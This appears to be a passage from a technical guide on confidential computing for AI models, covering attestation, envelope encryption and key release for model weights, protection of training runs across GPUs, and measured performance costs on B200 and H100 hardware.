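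The IETF's SEAT working group is working on combining attestation with TLS, but its participants disagree about the design. One draft was withdrawn in July 2026 after the relay findings. A successor draft keeps evidence in the handshake and adds a second check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the second check makes the first unnecessary. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a draft written by people on both sides of this dispute, describes what any solution should achieve.

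*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also describes a proposal, TLSLatch, that keeps the existing TLS software. TLSLatch puts a hash of the server's temporary Diffie-Hellman value into the evidence, and the client checks it against a hash of the value it received. An intruder who passes on the genuine value cannot work out the connection's keys, and one who substitutes another value fails the check. TLSLatch must also confirm that the value came from a live connection inside the protected VM. The approach seems sound, but Sardar and colleagues hold that the evidence needs to include a shared secret.

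Until the IETF agrees on a standard, the owner in the example should attest after the handshake and also require a certificate that identifies the server.

### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in attestation cause a bad machine to pass, so they don't show up in normal operation. The owner has to test the verifier with machines and reports that should fail.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reference values are out of date | A properly updated machine fails, or one with firmware that has a known flaw passes |
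| The verifier accepts debug mode | A VM that allows debugging passes, or a GPU in devtools mode does |
| The verifier checks only the processor's report | The server passes with a GPU's confidential mode switched off |
| The verifier checks only the GPUs' reports | The server passes with an ordinary VM |
| The verifier does not check the nonce | The same report passes twice |
| The verifier ignores the connection | A report passes with an empty binding field, or over a different connection |
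| The verifier ignores who runs the machine | The same software passes on a server in another company's data centre |

On an AMD server, a VM's policy can permit debugging, which lets the host have the Secure Processor decrypt the VM's memory. The VM's attestation report still has a valid signature and software measurement, so a client can detect the problem only by checking the report's policy field. Trail of Bits found that Meta's client did not enforce all the protections available in that field.

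Operators often discover that their reference values are out of date when good machines fail the check after a driver or firmware update. An operator under pressure to restore the service may then turn off the check. It is safer to add the new values before the update and remove the old ones once every machine has been updated. If the old values stay on the list, a hostile host can reinstall the earlier firmware, exploit a flaw that the update fixed, and still pass the check.

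## Encrypting the model and releasing its key

The owner of the example model encrypts the 1 TB of weights before they leave the company. The rented server receives the key only after its nine attestation reports pass, so a server that fails the check can't decrypt the weights.

### Two keys for one model

The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A 32-byte data encryption key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key then encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The wrapped data key can sit in ordinary storage beside the weights because it is useless without the key encryption key, which stays inside a key management service.

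The key service therefore handles only the 32-byte data key, not the 1 TB file. The owner can also replace the key encryption key without re-encrypting the weights, by having the service unwrap the data key and wrap it again under the new key. If the data key leaks, the owner has to re-encrypt the whole model with a new one, but a thief who has the leaked key and a copy of the old file can still decrypt that copy.

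Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a good key service never gives out its keys and performs only a few fixed operations, such as decryption. To read the model, a person or program needs the service's permission instead of a copy of the key. This removes the key as a target for thieves but adds the policy that decides who gets permission.

### Why the file has to be in pieces

AES-GCM, the cipher that protects transfers to the GPU, is also a natural choice for the stored weights, but it cannot encrypt 1 TB as a single message. NIST, the US standards institute, limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits (about 69 GB) in Special Publication 800-38D.

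The limit comes from a counter. AES-GCM splits a message into blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it encrypts the message's initialization vector (IV) together with a 32-bit counter, and uses the result as a mask to hide the data. The counter has 2³² values, two of which are unavailable for data, so the longest message is:

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

This is just under 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB. Dividing 1,000 GB by 68.7 GB gives 14.6, so the owner needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. If each piece goes to only one GPU, the owner needs 16, because each GPU's 125 GB needs two.

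If a program ignored the limit, the counter would start again and two blocks would get the same mask. An attacker who combined the two encrypted blocks could cancel out the mask and learn how the original blocks differ. The same thing happens if two messages share a key and an IV, which is an easier mistake to make. If the owner numbers the pieces from 1 and uses the numbers as IVs, encrypting the next version with the same data key would repeat every IV. An operator with both files could then work out how the old and new weights differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the size of weights makes it easier to exceed a cipher's limits, especially when one key encrypts several models or the same weights repeatedly. The owner can avoid both problems by generating a new data key for each version.

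The pieces should be much smaller than 64 GiB. The confidential VM should not use any part of a piece until it has checked the authentication tag for the whole piece, so large pieces tie up a lot of memory. If the example file is split into 15,625 pieces of 64 MB, the VM can check one, send it to a GPU and reuse the memory. The tag should also cover the model's version and the piece's number, so that the check fails if the host swaps two pieces or substitutes one from an older version.

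### From upload to first answer

The owner uploads the encrypted pieces and the wrapped data key. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* (CVM means confidential VM), the encrypted weights can be stored in the VM's disk image, on encrypted storage that the VM mounts, or in a storage service from which the VM fetches them after it starts. Storing 1 TB of weights in a file separate from the image is more practical, because the owner can then change the weights without rebuilding the image.

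The image contains the serving program, GPU libraries, an attestation client and code for start-up and health checks. NVIDIA wants it to contain nothing else and wants remote login disabled. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the image as encrypted, but the part that requests the key has to start unencrypted because the VM has no key yet.

The service provider starts the VM with all eight GPUs attached. The following sequence combines the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

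1. The verifier sends the VM a fresh nonce.
2. The VM generates a key pair for this request only, and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. The VM collects the reports from the processor and the GPUs. The signed evidence includes the nonce and the one-time public key.
4. The VM sends the evidence and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection. The messages pass through the host, which cannot read them.
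5. The verifier checks the evidence against the owner's policy.
6. If the evidence passes, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
7. The VM recovers the data key with its private key. It then fetches the weights, decrypts them piece by piece and passes them to the GPUs.
8. The serving program begins to accept requests.

The data key is encrypted with the VM's one-time public key, so an intruder who relays the VM's evidence from another machine gets a data key that only the VM can decrypt. A bug that leaked the matching private key would defeat this protection, but the VM needs the private key for only a few moments and nobody loads it from outside.

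The VM must also confirm that the reply came from the owner's key service, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. Otherwise, a hostile host could supply its own data key and model, and the hospital's notes would go to a model that nobody had approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception of this traffic "potentially devastating". It could happen, for example, if the program inside the VM fails to check the key service's certificate.

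The data key should exist only in protected memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) specifies that the key never goes to disk. NVIDIA lets the VM write decrypted weights to its own encrypted storage only if the policy permits it.

The hospital can now send its first prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to handle it. In one, the service provider decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the VM, so the provider can read the hospital's notes but not the weights. In the other, the hospital checks the VM's attestation and encrypts the notes with a public key it contains, so that only the VM can read them. The VM runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out. NVIDIA requires any component that can read prompts or answers to be inside the attested boundary. The service provider therefore cannot put an ordinary gateway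 in front of the VM to decrypt requests and check who sent them.

### When several applications share a machine

The sequence above assumes that one VM runs one application. Confidential AI, which sells its own version of Kubernetes, put a whole node (a machine that runs many pods) inside one confidential VM. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* reports that the attestation covered the software present when the node started, but not the containers that started later. Two pods with different programs therefore had the same attestation, and either could have fetched the other's keys.

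Confidential AI had to create an identity for each application and tie it to the attestation. A pod that runs a different program, or the same program with different arguments, can still get the encrypted volume but not the key. The arguments matter because an approved program may have an option that writes sensitive data to a log.

NVIDIA's container design avoids the problem by giving each pod its own VM. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that a key broker passes the pod's evidence to an attestation service, which can consult the online verifiers that NVIDIA and Intel run. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the VM a token, which the VM uses to request a particular key.

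### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support policies based on attestation | The provider can reach it, and a stolen administrator account can change the policy |
| A machine the model owner controls | Separate from the cloud account and possibly in another company's data centre | The owner must build it securely, protect its connection to the VM and check attestations correctly |
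| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE, and no outside connection is needed | The owner must still build it, and must find a way to keep the key through restarts |

The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to defeat, as the earlier example of a stolen administrator account shows. On AWS, the intruder finds the key that protects the weights and adds a line to its policy that lets their own account decrypt with it. The service then grants the intruder's decryption request because it satisfies the policy.

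Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the model, however strict it was. An owner who uses the cloud's service should at least require a second person to approve every edit. This does not protect the model from the cloud provider, the party the owner in the example wants to exclude, because the provider has physical and network access to the machines that enforce the policy.

The benefit of moving the service to the owner's own machine is that one stolen cloud account no longer gives access to both the encrypted file and its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the move eliminates the risk that an intruder edits the policy, but someone who breaks into the owner's machine can edit it there. The owner also takes on difficult engineering, and a mistake in the code that checks attestations could release the key to a malicious program.

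Running the key service inside the TEE gives the strongest protection, and SL4 in effect requires it. It also makes the first upload harder. If the TEE generates the key and never releases it, the owner can't encrypt the weights with it at headquarters and must first send them to the TEE encrypted under another key. If the TEE then shuts down without saving its key, the encrypted file becomes unreadable. The owner would need a second copy of the model, and that copy would need protection too.

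As a compromise, Confidential AI runs the key broker in its own confidential VM. The operator of that machine can't read the keys, and the broker keeps running when a serving VM restarts. For the example, the best choice below SL4 is a key service on the owner's premises, ideally in a TEE or a hardware security module.

### Who does what in NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for confidential VMs is meant for companies that run another firm's model in their own data centre. It divides the work so that no party needs access to everything. The table uses "service provider" for what NVIDIA calls the platform operator and leaves out the end user, who only supplies prompts.

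| Party | What it controls | What it is not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, contents of the VM image, encryption and the policy for releasing the key | The data owner's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Data owner | Who may use the service, which data goes in, and what the service logs and keeps | Decrypted weights, model keys and the model's internals |
| Service provider | Servers, host firmware, the launch of VMs, networking and storage | Decrypted weights, model keys and the memory of the running VM |
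| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools and start-up code | Production keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway, user interface and rules for who can do what | Model keys and decrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service | Administration of the host or the VM |

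The model owner decides which measurements to approve, and the key-release authority stores them and enforces the policy. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* allows the model owner to act as the key-release authority or hire someone else to do it. The service provider can start a VM but cannot make the verifier accept it. A dishonest key-release administrator could decrypt the model only after getting a copy of the encrypted file, so theft is much easier if the same people control both storage and keys.

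In NVIDIA's architecture, the model owner first uploads its keys to a key service on the customer's premises. The model owner writes the policy, but the customer, whom it doesn't trust, has the machine in its building. By the standard of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this breaks the guarantee if only software protects the keys. NVIDIA's design allows for a hardware security module, and a model owner with valuable weights should insist on one or run the service elsewhere.

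NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* builds the system with two Fortanix products, one for attestation and one for keys. The customer can install them on site or use them through Fortanix's online service. Using one supplier for both is convenient, but a serious flaw or a dishonest insider at that supplier could undermine both attestation and key release. NVIDIA ran its example validation on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, not B200s.

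### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems has its own way of specifying who may unlock a model. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has asked providers to cooperate on open protocols for attestation and for delivering secrets. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published one proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, for developers whose models run on customers' machines. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

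A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights. It lists the measurements of the serving software that may load them and the hardware evidence the VM must present. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key release follows much the same steps as above, with a single-use challenge and a one-time key.

The key service must know in advance which manifest applies to the model. Otherwise, an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request, as Siddique points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. This safeguard does not stop an intruder who controls the key service and can change its record of the valid manifest.

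Permission under a manifest expires unless the VM renews it at set intervals. A VM that fails to renew must stop serving the model and wipe the model's key, so a developer could withdraw a model when a contract ends or when someone finds a flaw in the approved software. Enforcing the expiry requires a clock that the host can't slow down. Wiping the key leaves the decrypted weights in the GPUs' memory, so the serving program has to erase those too. Siddique concedes that a state change in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

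The public demonstration tests only the logic of the policy. It runs the key service and the model server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence, a placeholder key and no model weights. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The reference software also passed all 91 cases in its test suite, but these use synthetic certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

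OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. That would be better evidence, but it is the company's own account. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and its value as a common format will depend on whether other companies build software that works with it. Pogorelec notes that the specification also inherits a weakness from attestation. If an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the key service cannot tell the attacker's signature from the chip's.

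### Watching the key and guarding the encrypted file

Every normal release goes through the key service, so its log is the best place to notice misuse. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for an entry for each release, refusal or error, with the key identifier, request identifier and policy version. The log must not contain keys, prompts, answers or model data.

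In the example, one VM controls all eight GPUs and needs one key release each time it starts. A release with no matching restart is therefore a sign of theft, as is a policy change that nobody requested. The log should go to a system that the key service's administrators can't alter, or the intruder in the AWS example could delete the evidence. Even a prompt alert may come too late if the intruder already has the encrypted file, since one release is enough to decrypt it.

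For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs the key. A server that runs for a month might need the service for a few minutes, so an intruder would have very little time to request a key. The drawback is slower recovery, because a VM that crashes at night stays down until someone connects the service. The owner could automate the connection, but a hostile host could then bring the service online at any time by restarting the VM. An offline service is also hard to combine with the renewals in a Weight Custody Manifest, which require the VM to get fresh permission regularly. Keeping the service offline suits a model that runs for long periods on a few servers better than one whose owner frequently adds and removes servers.

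A thief may also copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to read them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several events that could later make decryption possible, including a break-in at the key service, a breakthrough against the cipher and the arrival of powerful quantum computers.

AES with a 256-bit key is expected to withstand quantum computers, so the more likely weak point is how the data key is delivered. Many systems would encrypt the data key for the VM with RSA or elliptic-curve methods, which a large quantum computer could break. A service provider that had kept the encrypted file and recorded the network traffic could then recover the data key from the recording and decrypt the file. The owner can prevent this by using a post-quantum method, such as NIST's 2024 ML-KEM standard, for both the one-time key and the connection.

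A later break-in at the key service is a more ordinary danger. A thief who copied the encrypted weights probably has the wrapped data key too, since it is usually stored beside them, and needs only the key encryption key to unwrap it. The owner can prevent this attack by rewrapping the data key under a new key and destroying the old one, including any backups. Rewrapping alone doesn't help, because the old key can still unwrap the stolen copy.

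## Protecting training data and runs that span many accelerators

A finished model enters the server once, as an encrypted file, and does not change while the service runs. During training, the weights change every few seconds for weeks or months. New data arrives throughout, the software keeps saving copies of the unfinished model, and engineers step in when something breaks, all of which moves secrets in and out of the accelerators.

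Training also takes far more memory. Suppose the developer of the example model uses Adam, a common optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights), with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Each parameter then needs about 16 bytes. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient (a number that shows how to change the weight to reduce the model's errors), and twelve hold the optimiser state, which consists of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A trillion parameters therefore need 16 TB. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists 183 GB of usable memory for a B200, so the developer needs at least 88 GPUs in 11 servers just to hold these numbers. A real run would use many more to finish in a reasonable time.

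### What has to stay sealed

| What to protect | What a thief could learn | Where it leaves the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The records themselves | It normally only enters, through the confidential VM and the staging buffer |
| Gradients | Some of the training examples, and how the model is changing | Over NVLink to GPUs in the same server, and over the network to other servers |
| Activations (the intermediate results of each layer) | Information about the records and the model | Over the same links, when several GPUs share a layer or pass work along |
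| Optimiser state | A precise copy of the weights | In checkpoints, or when software moves it to the server's memory to free space on the GPU |
| Checkpoints | The whole unfinished model | Through the staging buffer to the VM, then to storage |
| Logs | Settings, error messages and sometimes records | Through the VM to monitoring systems |
| Training code | The developer's methods | It normally only enters, but copies remain on engineers' machines |

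The dataset reaches the GPU by much the same encrypted route as the weights do in serving, except that the confidential VM first groups the records into batches, as Lee, Wang and colleagues explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). The VM must decrypt the records as they arrive from storage, so it needs the dataset's key for the whole run, whereas a serving VM can discard the weights' key after a few minutes.

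An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from gradients, especially when only a few examples contributed to them. Someone with an early checkpoint, the optimiser's settings and every later gradient could also repeat the updates and reproduce the final weights. These risks are easy to overlook because gradients look like meaningless numbers.

Logs need their own policy because a program that prints the record it failed on, or saves the contents of memory when it crashes, can put private data in a file that dozens of engineers can open. The developer should decide in advance which numbers may leave the VM, such as the average error and the speed of the run, and have the program withhold everything else.

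### Checkpoints and debugging

A checkpoint lets the developer resume training after a failure. For the example model, each checkpoint contains the 12 TB of optimiser state, including the precise weights. If the software saves one every hour for 30 days and deletes none, it writes 720 checkpoints totalling 8.6 petabytes. A thief who copies just the precise weights from one of the later checkpoints gets a nearly finished model.

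The VM should encrypt each checkpoint under a new data key before writing it to storage. It must also store the wrapped key outside itself, because the VM may fail. Its replacement must then pass attestation and ask the key service to unwrap the key. A key service that is normally offline can suit a stable serving system, but servers in a large training run can fail at any hour, and the other machines would sit idle until the service came online.

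Encryption does not stop a hostile host from supplying an old checkpoint in place of the latest one. The old file is genuine, so it will pass its integrity check, and the run will lose days of work, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. The developer can prevent this by recording the newest checkpoint's number and hash where the host cannot change them, and having the VM compare any checkpoint it loads against them before resuming.

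Even a planned restart disrupts training more than serving. If the GPU software cannot replace session keys while a VM is running, restarting one VM to get new keys would halt the whole run, because the other servers would have to wait for its gradients.

Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still ran in confidential mode, but with tracing of GPU programs switched off. The GPU's ordinary timing function sometimes returned negative durations. Both restrictions are deliberate and guard against side channels. Engineers can still measure overall speed and trace activity in the VM.

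To examine a fault more closely, developers can reproduce it with artificial data on a GPU in devtools mode. A GPU in this mode should fail attestation and so never receive the real data. But some faults appear only with thousands of GPUs or with one particular record. Developers then have to add a diagnostic to the training program, have someone review it, and approve the program's new measurement before the run can continue. This takes time, and people in a hurry to restart an expensive run will be tempted to skip the review.

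### Encrypted links inside one server

When GPUs train on different batches, they have to add up their gradients before they change the weights. A common method is the ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes data to the next one in a circle. With eight GPUs, it works as follows:

1. Each GPU divides its gradients into eight chunks.
2. In each of seven rounds, every GPU sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each GPU ends up with the complete sum for one chunk.
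3. In seven more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished sums around the ring until all of them have every chunk.

If the links are untrusted, the sender has to encrypt each chunk and the receiver has to decrypt it, because a GPU cannot add its numbers to ciphertext in this scheme. In the second half of the exchange, a GPU in the middle of the ring decrypts a finished sum and encrypts it again for the next GPU. Each of the eight GPUs therefore encrypts 14 chunks and decrypts 14 per exchange. Lee and colleagues point out that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of GPUs.

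They study the simplest form of training, in which every GPU holds the whole model. The example model is too large to fit on one GPU, so its GPUs would have to split the layers and exchange activations as well as gradients.

NVIDIA's Hopper generation did not encrypt this traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs, one confidential VM receives all eight and data crosses NVLink in plaintext. The host's software cannot read the GPUs' memory, but someone who managed to tap the links could read the gradients. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one VM. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated circuits do this at close to the link's full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that training with 16-bit numbers on eight B200s still took 11 to 13 per cent longer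 in confidential mode.

Confidential mode also removes multicast, which lets a GPU send one copy of its data to the NVLink switch for delivery to several GPUs at once. Without it, the software has to send separate copies or pass the data from GPU to GPU. A likely reason is that each pair of GPUs has its own key, so the recipients could not all decrypt the same ciphertext. Programs that depend on multicast need a replacement routine, and Asad and Grunseid had to adapt one such program.

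### Traffic between servers

The 11 servers in the example also have to exchange gradients over a network. Training clusters usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. Current B200 servers cannot use it in confidential mode, because the GPU's firewall blocks all other devices, including the network card, from accessing its protected memory.

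The data has to take a detour through both servers' processors:

1. The first GPU encrypts its gradients and writes them to the staging buffer.
2. The confidential VM decrypts them in its private memory, then encrypts them again under a key it shares with the VM on the second server.
3. The network card sends this ciphertext to the second server.
4. The second VM decrypts the gradients, encrypts them for its own GPU and puts them in its staging buffer.
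5. The second GPU fetches and decrypts them.

The gradients thus go through three rounds of encryption and decryption, compared with one over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this path because they had only one server. They note that it also cannot use the fast type of memory buffer normally used for network transfers, so its overhead could be much higher than the 11 to 13 per cent they found inside a server.

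Each VM must also verify that the other VMs belong to the run, because an impostor could collect gradients or damage the model by sending false ones. Eleven servers form 55 pairs, so having one verifier attest every VM and give each a short-lived certificate is simpler than having every pair check each other.

TDISP, the standard that lets a confidential VM admit a PCIe device to its trusted environment, could remove the detour. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work again inside the protected boundary if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP. PCIe IDE, the companion standard for link encryption, would protect the data between the chips. AMD, which helped develop TDISP, says the standard also requires a device to isolate the VM's data from the host's software.

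The developer would then have to trust the network card, its firmware and its manufacturer. PCIe IDE also protects data only as far as the card, so the card or the software must still encrypt anything sent over the cable.

Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases of Linux support for this: encrypting the PCIe link, letting the VM lock and accept a device, enabling direct access to private memory, and attesting the device. The February 2026 patches addressed the second phase for AMD processors. In April, Kardashevskiy and other developers were still discussing how such devices should stop using the staging buffer. In June, Asad and Grunseid's Intel server still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

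A larger machine can avoid much of the problem by keeping more traffic off the network. In *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, NVIDIA describes the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single trusted execution environment. The rack combines TDISP and PCIe IDE with encryption on NVLink and on the direct links between CPUs and GPUs. Attestation also covers the network cards.

Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, so a rack has up to 20.7 TB. The 16 TB of training state for the example model would fit and leave some space for activations. One rack would probably be too slow to train such a model from scratch, but it could be enough to adapt one. NVIDIA's example of a large job is a model with ten trillion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would fill almost eight racks, so gradients would still have to cross a network. NVIDIA is also describing its own product, and independent tests of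 the rack's isolation would be more convincing.

### Training on records that nobody else may read

Hospitals that are not allowed to show one another their records can pool them in a TEE to train a shared model. The hospitals first agree on a training program and have it audited. Each then encrypts its records under its own key, and its key service releases that key only to a VM that proves it is running the agreed program. Any hospital can stop a future run by withholding its key. The hospitals must also agree beforehand on who receives the finished model, because the model may reveal some of the records it was trained on.

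Because the combined data is kept secret, nobody can look through it for mistakes. One hospital might record weight in pounds and another in kilograms, or a dishonest participant might submit false records. The program has to check for such problems itself and report them without revealing the records.

Another method, federated learning, leaves the records where they are. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. In 2022, Pati, Baid and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that they had used this method to train a model on data from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33 per cent better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons could target, and 23 per cent better at outlining the whole tumour.

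The result shows that institutions can gain a lot from joint training without pooling their records. But the changes that sites send to the central server can reveal information about the records, just as gradients can, so the server is a good place for a TEE. Federated learning also gives every participant a copy of the model. That may be acceptable for a medical tool built by the hospitals themselves. A company that wants to hide its weights, however, would need a TEE at every site, and would find one attested cluster easier to protect than 71 separate ones.

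### Keeping new weights from the people who made them

A developer may want to prevent even its own staff from reading the weights of models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to do this. The developer can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the finished weights before they leave it. Or it can train on ordinary servers with strong security controls, encrypt the finished weights for the serving system, and then destroy every unencrypted copy.

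Training a model inside a TEE removes the period when an insider could copy its weights. But staff must then do all their work on the model, including safety tests and research on its internal workings, through approved programs. Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX to release keys to attested training programs as well as serving programs, but tested its performance only for serving. If the only copy of the key is in the TEE, a failure could make months of work unreadable, so the developer needs a protected backup.

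Hardening and destruction work with today's clusters and debugging tools. But destruction comes too late to stop anyone who copied the weights during the run. It is also hard to verify, because copies may survive in old checkpoints, backups, crash files and researchers' own directories. Encrypting every checkpoint from the first day makes destruction easier, since destroying the keys makes all the encrypted copies useless at once, though any plaintext copies would remain.

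For a run across many servers, hardening with encrypted checkpoints is more practical than a TEE until direct access between GPUs and network cards works in confidential mode. A TEE is already realistic for smaller jobs. The example model's weights take up 1 TB of the roughly 1.46 TB of memory on eight B200s. The rest could be enough to fine-tune a small set of added weights on a hospital's records while the original weights stay fixed. The TEE would protect the hospital's records and the added weights, but it could not undo an earlier theft of the original model.

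No frontier-scale training run appears to be publicly known to have happened entirely inside TEEs. Developers publish little about how they secure their clusters, so one could have done this without announcing it, but until recently the hardware made that unlikely. NVIDIA describes Blackwell NVL72 racks as the basis of many of the largest AI deployments. Its comparison of processors lists confidential computing as supported on the new Vera but not on Grace, the processor in the Grace Blackwell racks. According to the Sina report on Confidential Bare Metal, support for those racks came only in October 2026. Asad and Grunseid measured training runs on a single server, with models of 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters. NVIDIA's ten-trillion-parameter example is an estimate of how many GPUs a hypothetical run would need.

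## What the protection costs in speed, and how to reduce it

A GPU in confidential mode calculates almost as fast as an ordinary one, because it keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory. It loses time when it receives commands from the CPU or exchanges data with the CPU or other GPUs, so the total loss depends on how often the software makes it do so. Published figures for the loss when serving a model range from about 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

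### The B200 measurements

Asad and Grunseid report the most detailed results for the GPU in the example. They ran each test twice on one Intel server with eight B200s, using the same disks, model files and GPUs and changing only whether the VM and GPU protection was on.

The main test served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, to 32 users at once. Each prompt had 1,024 tokens and each answer had 2,048. Protection reduced throughput by about 3 per cent on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent on four. On a single GPU, a well-configured server lost less than 1 per cent under most loads, while standard software lost 34 to 39 per cent. An operator who loses 35 per cent needs about 50 per cent more GPUs to serve the same users.

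Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential-computing software and benefits from a small measured slowdown. However, their method is careful, and they report bad results as well as good ones. They ran the main test five times in each mode but most others only once, so a difference of a point or two between the single-run results means little.

The unprotected runs also used a VM, so the figures leave out the slowdown from virtualisation itself. The study did not cover AMD processors, traffic between servers, or the time needed for attestation and starting a VM. Its largest model had 397 billion parameters, well short of the trillion in the example.

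### What other groups found

NVIDIA reports similar losses on a server with B300s, a faster version of the B200. Its table omits the time to first token (the wait before an answer begins), although NVIDIA lists this among its measurements. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so an operator who normally uses that option could lose more speed than NVIDIA reports.

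Two studies of the H100 come from organisations that do not sell confidential GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) found small losses in speed that shrank as batches and prompts grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, Mozilla, 2026) reported gaps between protected and unprotected speed of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, calculated as a share of the protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, the usual measure, the losses were 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

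Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) put the loss below 5 per cent for most typical queries. Some sellers have since reported far larger losses on the B300, both in Phala's *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), a post from Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside TEEs.

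| Source | Hardware | What it served | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 3% of throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.0 to 7.5% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, default settings | 13 to 28% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, untuned software | 30 to 48% of throughput |
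| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 | 4 to 8% of throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15 and 17.5% of throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8-billion-parameter model, 128-token prompts and answers | 35 to 74% longer between tokens |

Software explains much of this spread. Kimi K2.6 is the closest match to the example because it has about a trillion parameters. But Verma and Drean ran it on vLLM, a popular serving program that nobody had adapted to confidential mode. On a smaller model, they found that adapted programs could cut the added delay between tokens from about 30 per cent to about 1 per cent.

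### A fixed cost for each command

The processor sends the GPU a stream of commands, each of which starts a small program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per command without protection and 15.7 µs with it. They attribute the extra 12 µs to the encrypted command path.

To see how this adds up, the researchers wrote a test program that imitates a model writing answers for eight users, one token per user in each step. Each step runs 36 layers of five multiplications, plus one final multiplication, which makes 181 commands.

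| How the processor sends the commands | Protection off | Protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| As one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (4%) |

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the CPU can start with a single command. Using one removes nearly all of the added delay because the GPU no longer waits for 181 separate messages.

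The added time per command explains only part of the gap in the first row. At 12 µs each, 181 commands add 2.2 milliseconds (ms), but the gap is 3.7 ms, and the paper does not explain the remaining 1.5 ms. It describes 12 µs as a minimum and reports about 31 µs per command when all eight GPUs are in confidential mode. The higher figure cannot explain the difference, because this test used one GPU and 31 µs per command would produce a gap of at least 5 ms.

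Verma and Drean measured an increase of 18.6 µs per command on a B300, which would give a delay of 3.4 ms. This suggests that commands sent in quick succession are each delayed by more than 12 µs, but the hardware was different. The owner should treat 12 µs per command as a lower bound when estimating the delay.

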